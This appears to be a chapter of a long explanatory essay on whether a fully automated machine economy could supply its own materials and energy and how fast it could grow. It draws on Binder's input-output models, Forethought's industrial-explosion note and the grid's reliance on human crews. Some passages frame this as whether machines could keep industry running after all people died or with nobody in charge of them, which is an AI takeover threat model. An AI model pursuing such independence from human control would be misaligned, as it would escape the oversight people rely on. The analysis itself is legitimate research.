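The molten silicon needs a container that won't contaminate it, so manufacturers use the rarer, high-purity quartz. Much of the world's supply comes from around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina. Companies there crush the rock and remove the other minerals by flotation, in which chemicals make some minerals stick to air bubbles while others sink. Acid removes more of the impurities, and hot chlorine gas removes still more for the purest grades. Manufacturers then melt the powder inside a spinning mold to make a bowl-shaped crucible, which lasts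 for only one or a few crystals.

Floods from Hurricane Helene stopped quartz production at Spruce Pine in September 2024, which made the site's importance obvious. An automated industry would need to keep mining this quartz or find a substitute. Manufacturers can make very pure quartz glass from chemicals, but it costs more. Machines could therefore do without Spruce Pine, but they would need to build plants to make the synthetic glass before their supply of crucibles ran out.

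### From copper ore to wire

Most electrical machines contain copper. Ore with 0.5% copper yields at most one ton of metal from 200 tons of rock, so most of the work consists of getting rid of everything else:

1. Machines dig up the ore, crush it and grind it to a fine powder.
2. Flotation lifts the copper minerals out of the powder and produces a concentrate with about 30% copper.
3. A smelter melts the concentrate, burns off the sulfur and removes the iron as slag. This leaves copper that is about 99% pure.
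4. A refinery casts this copper into slabs and hangs them in a bath of acid. An electric current carries the copper to another plate, where it builds up at about 99.99% purity. Gold, silver and other impurities sink to the bottom or stay in the liquid.
5. A mill melts the pure copper and draws it into wire.

None of these steps needs precision near that of a chip factory, and people have smelted copper for thousands of years. But the plants are enormous, and they use up acid, explosives, furnace bricks and the steel balls that grind the ore. To achieve material closure, machines would have to supply all of these as well.

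### When the best ore runs out

A fast-growing industry would quickly use up its best ore. Nearly all the copper people have ever mined, about 800 million tons, is still in use. To double the amount in use, machines would have to mine about as much copper as people have in all of history.

Binder has estimated how much this would slow growth. Halving the amount of metal in the ore roughly doubles the rock that a mine has to dig and grind for each ton of metal, so the mine needs about twice as much equipment. The smelter's costs hardly change, since it receives the same concentrate. The average copper content of ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder expects it to fall to about 0.25% in a world economy five times as large, which would double the equipment needed per ton. In an economy ten times as large, Binder expects ore with about 0.15% copper, which would require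 about 3.3 times as much equipment per ton as today.

Binder expects copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines combined to need two to three times as much capital per ton over the first several doublings of the economy. Iron mines would need at most about 1.5 times as much. This extra capital lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02 in Binder's model of a fully automated economy, which otherwise grows at about 0.79 a year, so the economy would double in about 329 days instead of 321.

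Mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for new equipment, so even if the cost of mining doubled, the total cost of a new machine would not rise by much. The supply chain also depends mostly on steel, and iron ore is plentiful.

This reasoning holds only while there is still ore to mine. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals have a "mineralogical barrier". Copper in ore forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rest of the rock. In ordinary rock, at concentrations below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through other minerals, and extracting them means breaking down the whole rock chemically, which could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. A tenfold larger economy would be mining ore with 0.15% copper, close to this barrier, so Binder's estimate is much more reliable for the first few doublings than for later ones.

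### Gold and silver

One reader of Binder's calculation worked out that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. This is plausible, because gold ore contains hundreds of times as much gold as common rock. The reader accepted that people would use less as the price rose, but pointed out that gold is fairly important in electronics.

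People have mined more than 200,000 tons of gold, though, and most of it is in jewelry, bars and coins rather than in industrial use. The electronics industry uses less than 300 tons a year. If an automated industry took over the whole stock, used 300 tons in its first year and then doubled its use every year, the gold would last between nine and ten years. By then the industry would have grown several hundredfold.

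Industry could also use less gold and silver. Chipmakers have already replaced gold with copper in many of the fine wires that connect chips to their packages. Silver is harder to spare, because industry uses more than half of the yearly supply, much of it in solar panels. But copper can replace it in the panels, and manufacturers have started to switch. A shortage of gold and silver would therefore probably force some redesign without stopping growth.

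### Replacing scarce metals

Aluminum, the most common metal in the Earth's crust, is a good substitute for copper. An aluminum cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminum. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which is a problem in a robot's wrist but not in a pump. The lunar factory's design used aluminum instead of copper from the start.

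Some substitutes are much worse. The strongest permanent magnets, which many robot motors use, contain neodymium, and those that must work at high temperatures also contain a little dysprosium. Magnets made from common iron compounds store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, so motors that use them have to be bulkier. Neodymium and dysprosium are both available, but dysprosium makes up only a small part of the ores that contain it, so machines might have to process 50 to 100 tons of other rare earths for each ton of dysprosium.

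Binder's estimates leave out substitutes, new technology and seabed mining, so they may overstate depletion. One area of the Pacific floor holds about 270 million tons of nickel in loose lumps of rock, twice the known reserves on land. But each substitute material may need a new part design or a new refining process, and each new process needs its own equipment, as the NASA group found when they tried to close their list.

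### Recycling

Old machines are often a better source of metal than rock. An electric motor may be more than 10% copper, at least 20 times as rich as typical ore. Its copper is also already metal, so a recycler doesn't have to extract it from minerals. Recycling steel or aluminum also takes far less energy than making it from ore.

Recycling can't supply much of the metal for rapid growth. Suppose output doubles every year and machines last ten years. The machines that wear out this year were built when output was about a thousandth of today's. Even if robots recovered every gram, scrap would supply only about 0.1% of the metal needed this year, and the rest would have to come from mines.

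In an industry that has stopped growing, scrap could supply nearly all the material it needs. But a system that recovers 90% of its metal in each round of recycling has only 35% left after ten rounds (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Mines would have to replace the lost metal, though they could be much smaller. Recycling is therefore more useful for keeping an industry going indefinitely than for making it grow.

If all the people died, as in Cotra's test, machines would have an unusually large supply of scrap. The world's buildings, cables and appliances contain 800 million tons of copper, about 35 years of mining at today's rate, and the machines would have no use for most of those buildings. But to get the copper, robots would have to pull wiring out of old walls, which is much less predictable than driving a truck around a mine.

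## Generating and delivering the energy

An automated industry would need energy for its mines, smelters, fabs and robots, and for the computers they build. The world's data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, roughly the output of 55 large nuclear reactors. The agency first projected 950 terawatt-hours for 2030. In November 2026 it raised this to about 1,000 if governments keep to their stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). It expects data centers' carbon emissions to rise 70% by 2030, more slowly than their electricity use, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026).

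These projections could easily be wrong, because two trends have opposite effects on energy demand. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. But people are giving AI harder tasks, and making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Making the chips takes much less electricity than running them. TSMC used about 25 terawatt-hours in 2023 for all its products. Robots would add to the demand. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) assumes that a working humanoid draws about one kilowatt, so ten million of them running nonstop would use 88 terawatt-hours a year. If building a robot takes 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about as much as making aluminum, a 70-kilogram robot would take 3,500 kilowatt-hours to build, which is what it would use in about five months of nonstop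 work.

The world generates more than 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Machines that took over today's power stations would start with far more than their computers, fabs, robots, mines and smelters need. The difficulty would be keeping the stations running, and building more if the machines expanded their operations.

### How fast generators can multiply

How fast an industry with energy closure can grow depends on three numbers:

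- *T* is the energy payback time, the number of years a generator must run to produce the energy used in making it.
- *L* is the number of years it lasts.
- *f* is the share of its output that goes into making more generators.

The number of generators then grows each year by about

*f* ÷ *T* − 1 ÷ *L*.

The first term is the rate at which new generators are added, and the second is the rate at which old ones wear out. Suppose a solar panel generates the energy used to make it in one year and lasts 25 years. If all the panels' output goes into making more panels, the growth rate is 1 − 0.04, or 0.96 a year, and the number of panels doubles in about nine months. If only a fifth goes into new panels and the rest is used for everything else, the rate falls to 0.16 and doubling takes more than four years. Replacing the panels that wear out takes 4% of the output.

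Real growth would be slower. The formula assumes that energy turns into working panels at once and that nothing else, such as glass or robots, ever runs short. (It slightly overstates the number of panels wearing out, since most panels in a growing industry are new, but that makes little difference.)

The panels themselves realistically take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. The Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany estimates roughly a year in sunny southern Europe and somewhat more in the north. Binder also gives about a year for silicon panels in large solar farms. These estimates depend on the accounting, because many count each unit of electricity as the larger amount of fuel that a power station would have burned to generate it.

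Binder gets a longer time, 1.6 years, for a whole power sector built from solar farms. The figure comes from American data on what each industry buys from the others, so it covers the supply chain as well as the panels. With *T* at 1.6, the fastest possible doubling takes about 14 months instead of nine. If only a fifth of the output goes into new panels, doubling takes about eight years.

The world's solar capacity has recently been doubling about every three years. If a panel takes one year to produce as much energy as was used to make it, making the new panels takes energy equal to about 27% of what the existing panels produce. But much of that energy comes from coal, because most of the factories are in China. Solar panels produce enough energy to make more solar panels, but nobody has yet built an industry that runs on them alone from the quartz mine to the finished panel.

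### Self-copying machines in the desert

The physicists Klaus Lackner of Los Alamos National Laboratory and Christopher Wendt of the University of Wisconsin proposed such an industry in their 1995 paper, *Exponential Growth of Large Self-Reproducing Machine Systems*. They had been talking over beer about why scientists no longer thought about big projects. They wanted to turn carbon dioxide from the air into rock, and decided that the machinery would be affordable only if it built itself.

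Bass described the plan in *Robot, Build Thyself*, an article for *Discover* magazine. Suitcase-sized robots called auxons, from the Greek for "to grow", would run on ceramic tracks among solar panels. Some would scrape up an inch of desert soil and others would carry it to electric ovens. More auxons would shape the resulting metals and silicon into parts and panels, and assemble them. Each auxon would respond to what was happening nearby, without a central computer. People could stop the system with a radio signal that switched off the panels.

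Ordinary soil is poor ore, with about 5% iron compared with 30% in a good mine, but Lackner and Wendt thought that plentiful energy would make up for this. Silicon would pull oxygen away from iron, magnesium and other metals in the hot soil. Carbon would then take the oxygen from the silicon so that the system could reuse the silicon, and further steps would recover the carbon. Some reactions would need about 2,200 °C. Lackner and Wendt avoided fluorides, which aluminum smelters use to lower the melting point of their ore, because fluorides are scarce in soil.

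A system covering a million square kilometers, about 4% of North America, was to produce 25 times as much electricity as the world then generated, or roughly 37 watts per square meter. A sunny desert receives about 250 watts per square meter averaged over day and night, so the system would have to turn about 15% of the sunlight into electricity. Good panels now convert more than 20%, so the claim is reasonable even though panels can't cover every meter of ground.

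The growth figures are harder to accept. Bass wrote that a system the size of a football field, doubling every six months, could cover North America in ten years. Ten years allows twenty doublings, which would multiply the area by about a million, to some 5,600 square kilometers. That is smaller than the White Sands Missile Range, the article's imagined site for the first colony. Covering the continent would take about 32 doublings, or 16 years.

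Doubling every six months also requires a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. By the payback formula, even if the whole system used all its output to grow, it would have to generate as much energy as it took to build in about eight months. Today's panels take longer, even though their factories start with good ore.

Lackner and Wendt hoped to start designing prototypes within months, but nobody ever built the system, and the gaps in the plan are enough to explain why. They had looked for a law of nature that would rule the system out and found none, but they had not drawn up blueprints for the robots. They treated making computer chips from soil as one more manufacturing step. Their estimate of the development cost ran from $1 billion to $100 billion because they had settled so little of the engineering. Meanwhile, ordinary factories made solar panels so cheap that nobody needed self-copying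 machines to get them. Lackner later became known for work on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, the problem that had started the conversation.

### What people do to keep the power on

Running the existing power system is a more immediate problem than building a new one in the desert. The research group AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants, and that many parts can break and need newly made replacements.

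Gas-fired power stations need a steady flow of fuel from pipelines, and coal-fired ones need deliveries by train or barge. At coal plants, people also use bulldozers to push coal in from the stockpile, and they remove the ash. Supplying fuel often requires electricity too. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, when the grid came within minutes of total collapse, power cuts shut down some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse.

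**Control rooms.** Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. Software already does most of this work. For example, American grid operators' programs recalculate the cheapest mix of power stations every five minutes. People approve repairs, decide what to do when several things fail together, and restart the system after a blackout.

In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms in an Ohio control room. The operators didn't realize that power lines were failing after sagging into trees, and the resulting blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Better monitoring software might have prevented the blackout, but people were still needed to trim the trees near the lines.

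An AI that runs on the grid it controls would have difficulty restarting that grid after a blackout. After Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning, using hydroelectric and gas stations and connections to neighboring countries. An AI would need computers with their own backup power to do the same, and it would have to finish before the batteries in the substations ran down.

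Drones inspect many power lines, and utilities in China use robots for some repairs on live wires. Repairing storm damage still takes large crews. After Hurricane Helene, about 50,000 workers from across the United States and Canada helped to restore power. They cleared fallen trees, put up new poles and reconnected wires in places where the roads had washed away.

**Transformers** raise the voltage for long-distance transmission and lower it for users. A large one can weigh hundreds of tons, and manufacturers build most to order, so a replacement can take years. Transformers often last for decades, which would give machines time to learn to make them. A small robot made by ABB, a Swiss engineering company, can swim through the oil inside a transformer and photograph damage, but people still have to repair the damage.

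**Cooling.** Power stations that boil water need cooling water to condense the steam, and nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat that has to be removed. By 2027 a single server rack, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the IEA. It would give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. If the cooling pumps stop, the computers have to slow down or switch off within minutes.

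AI servers also make the grid harder to run, because their demand can swing by more than half their rated power within a second. Batteries can absorb these swings, and the IEA thinks data centers may have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

### What machines have taken over

AI already monitors grids and transformers for signs of failure and helps operators send more power through existing lines. In an IEA survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest barrier to using more AI. This suggests that software could do more of the monitoring and planning even without further progress in AI. Repairs without people would depend on robots, as they would in mines and fabs.

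Building a solar farm suits robots unusually well because it means doing the same thing thousands of times on fairly flat ground. The American company Built Robotics sells a machine that drives the steel posts into the ground. In 2024 the American power company AES introduced Maximo, a robot that lifts the heavy panels into place, and has since used it on a large project in California. In 2025 a robot from the Chinese company Leapting mounted nearly 10,000 panels at a solar farm in New South Wales. Other robots clean panels in deserts.

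None of these robots builds a solar farm from start to finish. People still survey the site, deliver the panels, connect the cables and deal with whatever doesn't fit. But a solar farm is much easier to redesign around robots than an old coal station is. For example, engineers can use plugs that a gripper can handle.

### How long power stations would run unattended

Nobody has tested how long a large power station would keep running without people, so the estimates in this table are rough guesses based on how such plants work and on cases in which people were absent, far away or unable to make repairs.

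| Plant | Likely time without people | What would probably stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm with its own batteries | Years, with falling output | Dirt, plants, failed electronics |
| Hydroelectric | Weeks to months, perhaps longer | Blocked water intakes, faulty sensors |
| Wind farm | Months for most turbines | Faults that need a technician |
| Gas | Days to weeks | Loss of pipeline pressure |
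| Nuclear | Days to weeks | Automatic shutdown after a fault |
| Coal | Hours to days | Empty fuel bunkers, ash |

The best evidence that solar power can work without human maintenance comes from Mars. NASA's Opportunity rover ran on solar panels for more than 14 years without anyone touching it. Wind occasionally blew dust off the panels, but the rover lost power in 2018 when a storm blocked the sunlight for too long. The InSight lander lost power after four years because dust built up on its panels. On Earth, rain cleans panels but also helps plants grow over them. The electronics that convert the panels' current for the grid usually fail before the panels do.

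Operators control many hydroelectric stations remotely, with no staff on site, so a fault can go unnoticed. This happened in December 2005 at Taum Sauk, a station in Missouri that stores energy by pumping water uphill. A person standing beside the reservoir would have seen the problem, but the water-level sensors had come loose and gave readings that were too low, so the pumps kept running until the reservoir overflowed and its wall gave way.

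Nuclear reactors carry enough fuel to run for a long time. A reactor at Darlington in Canada set a record in 2021 by running for 1,106 days without stopping, but it had a full staff and took on new fuel as it ran. A fairly small fault or a disturbance on the grid would shut a reactor down automatically, and without people to restart it, it would stay off.

A reactor also keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so it still needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup generators and three reactors melted down. At the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine, diesel generators powered the cooling systems for a month in the fall of 2025 after the plant lost its outside power. The reactors needed less cooling because they had been shut down for years, but people still had to supply the diesel.

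Most of the times in the table also hold only if the grid stays up. The grid could fail long before the individual stations did, and ordinary solar farms switch off when that happens, even in full sunshine, because their electronics have to follow a signal from the grid. A solar farm meant to run alone needs electronics that can produce that signal themselves, as well as batteries. Such equipment is already on sale.

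A data center beside its own solar farm would be easier for machines to maintain than one that relies on many power stations and long power lines. Some developers are already bypassing the grid, though mostly with gas because it can run day and night. The IEA expects data centers to have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030. It calculates that these sites need 30 to 70% more generating capacity than their demand, to cover breakdowns and changing loads. Gas-powered sites still need a pipeline, and turbines are in short supply after orders rose by 70% in 2025.

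The solar farm would outlast the computers. AI Impacts gives the working life of a GPU as five to seven years, so a solar farm that lasted 25 years could power about four generations of chips. Machines that could maintain the panels but couldn't make chips would eventually have plenty of electricity but no working computers to use it.

### Oil, gas and coal

Fossil fuels are at first the best energy source for rapid industrial growth. The power stations, wells and pipelines already exist, and adding more takes relatively little equipment. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, fuel is the resource most likely to slow growth.

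Oil would run short first. People have already extracted about half of the oil they can expect to recover, and about 1,500 billion barrels remain. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including the oil that vehicles and factories would burn. Multiplying the stock by five would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, which is more than remains. Factories can make oil from coal, but they would have to do so on an enormous scale.

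Gas would last longer, because people have used only about a sixth of it. Doubling the stock would use about a tenth of the remaining gas, and increasing the stock tenfold would use about 85%.

There is enough coal for many doublings, though miners would have to dig deeper for it. The climate is the limit, because burning just the coal in today's proven reserves would release about as much carbon dioxide as people have emitted since the industrial revolution began. People would have a strong reason to forbid that. Climate damage would do much less to restrain machines if nobody were in charge of them, since they don't depend on crops, although hotter air and warmer rivers would make cooling harder.

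Binder tested the effect of oil and gas depletion by assuming that wells needed five times as much equipment for the same output. The economy's maximum growth rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58 a year, at which the economy would still double in about 14 months.

### Solar and nuclear power

An industry could also switch to electricity. Electric motors waste much less energy than engines, and Binder assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. Total electricity demand then rises by only about 42%. But solar farms, batteries and reactors require more equipment than gas power plants for the same power, and the industry has to build that equipment before it can build anything else.

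| Energy source | Maximum growth rate a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fossil-based mix | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| The same, with costlier oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.45 | 18 months |

The rates for nuclear and solar use the costs expected in 2030. They leave out construction time, which hurts nuclear power most. Most countries that build reactors take at least five years to build one. An economy that doubled every 17 months would become about 12 times as large in that time, so its planners would have to order about 12 times the capacity they needed when they placed the order. A solar farm can start producing power as soon as crews connect the first rows of panels.

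A reader of Binder's work pointed out that four hours of storage wouldn't power an all-solar industry through the night, and Binder agreed. The industry would need more storage, which would slow its growth further, or it would have to stop some work at night. A machine shop could easily do that, but an aluminum smelter couldn't, because the molten metal begins to freeze if the power stays off for several hours.

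Wind and hydroelectric power could help, but Binder thinks both are too limited to supply a much larger economy. Fusion is still speculative and would probably need large plants that take years to build.

### Panels that last only a year

Engineers design solar panels to last 25 years, and much of their weight is glass and metal that protects them from the weather. A fast-growing industry might not want such panels, because a short payback time speeds growth far more than a long life does. By the payback formula, panels with a payback time of one year and a life of 25 years allow capacity to grow at a rate of at most 0.96 a year. If the payback time were a tenth of a year and the life only one year, capacity could grow at 10 − 1, or 9 a year, and double in four weeks.

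Binder worked out a design on this principle with help from the AI model Claude. It uses a very thin layer of light-absorbing material under a plastic film, and includes batteries and 1,000 kilometers of transmission lines. The system would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it. Aluminum smelting accounts for nearly three of those days. Placing the factories beside the panels would cut the total to about four days, mainly because the lines need so much metal.

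The ten days don't include the wait for materials or the energy used to build the smelters and factories. That energy matters a lot when the industry is too young to have spread it over many years. When Binder added the factories and the processing and construction time, the fastest doubling took 16 days. Versions with and without storage and long power lines, and with up to 12 days of delay at each link in the supply chain, gave doubling times between about ten days and a month.

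These figures describe what energy would allow, but the rest of the industry might not keep up. They also rely on plentiful robot labor and on perovskite tandem solar cells, which manufacturers have not yet produced on a large scale. Perovskites tend to break down in moisture and heat, although that matters less if a panel has to last only a year. The basic claim that lighter panels would take less time to generate the energy used to make them is much more likely to be right than the estimate of 16 days.

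The design would run short of materials before it ran short of sunlight. At 100 terawatts, between five and six times the world's present power use, it would exhaust the known reserves of iodine and cesium. But seawater contains plenty of iodine, and Binder expects that engineers could design cells without cesium. Tin would run short at about 1,000 terawatts.

Land sets a firmer limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that covering all the world's land with solar panels would generate about 6,000 terawatts, compared with 18 terawatts at the start. Output could therefore double between eight and nine times. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that any steady growth uses up the Earth's energy resources surprisingly soon, and that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% a year to 15%. Demand would reach the land limit in about 195 years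 at 3%, and in about 40 years at 15%. An economy that doubled every 18 months would reach it in less than 13 years.

Sunlight doesn't run out as oil does, so an industry that reached this limit would have to stop growing but wouldn't have to shut down. If its solar panels lasted 25 years, it could maintain itself by using about 4 to 6% of its energy to replace them.

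## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

Besides energy, a growing industry needs machines and materials that depend on one another. Solar panels need steel and machine tools, steel mills need robots and electricity, and robots need chips. How fast the industry can grow depends on how long all these machines together take to make another full set. Economists can estimate this from records of what industries buy from one another. The estimates assume that machines can already do every job, so they show how fast an industry could grow under full automation but are not evidence that full automation will ever happen.

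### Input–output tables

An *input–output table* lists what each industry buys from every other. Aluminum smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft manufacturers buy aluminum. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. According to Binder, military planners then used it to study how quickly industry could prepare for a war with the Soviet Union.

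The US government surveys businesses every five years to make these tables, and the latest detailed set covers 2017. Other tables list the buildings and equipment each industry owns. Together they show roughly how much machinery it takes to produce anything, including more machinery.

John von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine with a tape, also worked out how fast an economy of this kind could grow. In his 1937 model, which QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains, a table *A* gives the goods that each activity uses up in a period, and a table *B* gives the goods it produces. If *x* is the list of levels at which the activities run, the economy uses *xA* and produces *xB*. It can grow by a factor α every period if

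*xB* ≥ α*xA*

for every good. In other words, this period's output has to cover next period's larger needs. Some mixes of activities allow faster growth than others, and the *von Neumann growth rate* is the fastest rate that any mix can keep up when the economy reinvests everything it makes.

### An economy with two products

Here is an example with invented numbers. An economy makes only machines and energy:

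- Making one machine a year ties up 0.8 machines in the machine works and takes 0.4 units of energy.
- Producing one unit of energy a year ties up 0.5 machines in the power plants.
- One machine in ten wears out every year.

The energy for one new machine a year ties up 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2 machines. With the 0.8 in the machine works, that makes one machine tied up for every machine made in a year. The growth rate is therefore

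1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) − 0.1 = 0.9 a year.

Anything that grows continuously at a rate *g* doubles in 0.693 ÷ *g* years, so the number of machines doubles in about nine months.

If energy needs twice as much machinery, perhaps because the best fuel has run out, the growth rate falls to 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.4) − 0.1, or 0.73, and doubling takes about 11 months. Growth slows by less than a fifth because most of the machines were in the machine works. For the same reason, poorer copper ore makes little difference to the growth of a whole industry.

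### The American economy without workers

*The AI Industrial Explosion* applies the same reasoning to 398 American industries. Binder adds two more, one that makes robots and one that sells computing. Computing replaces every worker, together with robots where the work is physical. Every industry otherwise keeps using its 2017 methods.

Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock does the work of about four full-time employees. If that labor is worth $30 an hour, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks. A server with eight GPUs, which costs about $425,000 including its share of the building, power supply and cooling, would replace about 130 people. The figure of 130 depends on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate of how much computing it takes to match a human brain.

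In the central case, this economy could grow at a rate of 0.788 a year and double in about 10.5 months. This assumes that the plants run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance. If they ran only as many hours as American plants actually do, the rate would be 0.56 a year and doubling would take about 15 months.

The economy that grows this fast would look very different from today's:

| Industry | Share of US output now | Share at maximum growth |
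|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Metal production | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

A fully automated industry would make few consumer goods and many buildings and machines. Today's economy reinvests much less. Binder's explanation is that a company has no use for another factory if it can't find people to work in it. If factories could also make the workers, this limit would disappear.

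The result also holds for other rich countries. Binder repeated a simpler version of the calculation for 18 of them, assuming free robots and computing and normal working hours. Leaving out Britain and Ireland, whose data were unreliable, the rates ran from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The United States was at the average, 0.54.

### Costs, delays and consumption

The next table starts with free labor and adds one complication per row. The last column is for plants that never stop, which is a theoretical limit.

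| Complication added | Growth rate a year | Doubling time | Rate if plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (robots and computing are free) | 0.85 | 10 months | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.79 | 10.5 months | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 12 months | 1.20 |
| Building and delivery take time | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.95 |
| People consume some of the output | 0.32 | 26 months | 0.57 |

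**Costlier robots and computing.** If robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing, the rate in the second row would fall by about two-fifths, from 0.79 to 0.46, although Binder later wrote that a tenfold increase in these costs wouldn't significantly affect growth. Doubling would still take only 18 months, which is very fast by ordinary standards. A bigger worry is that Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000, so the central estimate could be too low by much more than a factor of ten.

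**Delays.** A half-built factory produces nothing while the rest of the economy grows. If the economy grows at a rate *g* and equipment waits τ years before it starts work, the wait has the same effect as multiplying the equipment's cost by

*e*^(*g*τ).

A two-year wait multiplies the cost by nearly five at a growth rate of 0.79 a year, compared with adding only about 10% at 5% a year. Delays that hardly matter today would be very expensive in a fast-growing economy, though they also slow growth, which reduces the cost of waiting. With a two-year wait for every building and none for equipment, the central growth rate settles at 0.49 a year.

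Large factories usually take one or two years to build, but Tesla's in Shanghai took 168 days. Materials wait, on average, about half the construction time for the factory to be finished, because builders use some at the start and others just before the end. In the table, buildings wait six months on average and equipment waits one month. Six months is about right for a factory that takes a year to build, so the estimate doesn't depend on robots building faster than people do.

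**Consumption.** People would want to use some of the output instead of turning it all into more machines. Economists often estimate how much with this formula:

growth rate = (maximum rate − impatience) ÷ θ

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount future consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Estimates of θ run from about 1 to 2. If impatience is 0.05 and θ is 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 falls to 0.36. Binder's own example gives 0.32.

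Competition could speed up growth, because countries would not want to fall behind rivals that reinvest more. Suppose two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but one of them reinvests only half. After two years, the country that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the other.

One reader of the study asked who would buy all these goods, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another answered that the people who controlled the machines might get into an arms race or want to remake the world to fit their ideology or religion, and that there is no limit to what they could spend on either. Both readers were guessing about what people would want. A population of machines without people would have no customers, but it would still use part of its output to keep its own computers running, which would also count as consumption.

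### The first few years

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The two-product example shows why reaching that mix takes time. Suppose the economy has 100 machines, but 80 make things for people and only 20 make machines and energy. Those 20 produce 20 new machines a year, but 10 of the new machines replace worn-out ones, so the total grows at a rate of only 0.1 in the first year instead of 0.9.

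If the 80 machines that serve people keep doing so and all the additional machines make more machines, growth speeds up. The total doubles after about 2.6 years, again after another 1.1 years, and again after another 0.9 years.

Binder found the same pattern with the American tables, using a simplified set of 71 industries and keeping people's consumption at today's level or above. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again, because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Output of machinery and metals would double within months, because today's economy makes so little of them. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

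Taking apart today's buildings and machines for reuse would save at most a few months. People are using most of them, and much of the rest is housing, which is of little use for building a steel mill.

The boom might create jobs at first. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and idle factories would reopen. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

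This calculation starts with AI and robots that can do all the work, and with investors who immediately build what growth requires. Time spent learning to use the new machines would add to the four years. But the industry would probably have begun to change before full automation, which would give it a head start.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes the change as three stages:

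1. *AI-directed human labor.* People still do the physical work, but AI plans it, watches it through cameras and tells them how to do it better.
2. *Fully autonomous robot factories.* Robots and other machines replace the people and build more factories.
3. *Nanotechnology.* Very small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

The first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. Better workers would double output, better-run companies would triple it, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double it again. These are guesses based on the gaps between average and top performers. The best companies may owe part of their lead to a good location or a popular brand, which AI couldn't give to every company, so tenfold looks optimistic. This stage would also leave industry as dependent on people as before.

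The second stage is the one that Binder's model covers. Davidson and Hadshar estimated its initial speed in two ways:

- *From factories.* American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If they had made nothing but more capital, it would have taken about two years to double. Running day and night under better management could bring this down to a year or less.
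- *From robots.* A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But somebody would have to build new factories to make so many robots, and hurrying would be expensive, which stretches the time to one or two years. Cheap AI engineering might then cut it to about a year.

The note puts the doubling time at about a year, although its appendix also gives "a few years". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

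This is close to Binder's figure, but the method is much cruder. It treats all manufacturing, from bakeries to machine works, as a single block and doesn't trace a machine's parts back to their raw materials. Binder's tables do, so they can show which industry would slow the others down. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it seems, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the factory method.

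Unlike Binder's main calculation, the note allows for technology to improve with practice. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled a few times. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect the growth rate itself to double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take 18 months in total, the three after that nine months, and so on. The formula would then give an infinite number of robots after six years, so some limit, such as a shortage of energy, would have to slow growth before then.

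One estimate of the fastest possible speed is based on biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains, so complicated things can copy themselves quickly. But animals reproduce without smelting metal or printing circuits, so their doubling times are weak evidence of how fast a chip factory could copy itself.

Small machines have an advantage because many processes run faster at a smaller scale. An engineer who commented on Binder's series calculated that a self-copying machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks. However, heating and electric motors don't scale the same way, and nobody has built such a shop.

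### What the calculations take for granted

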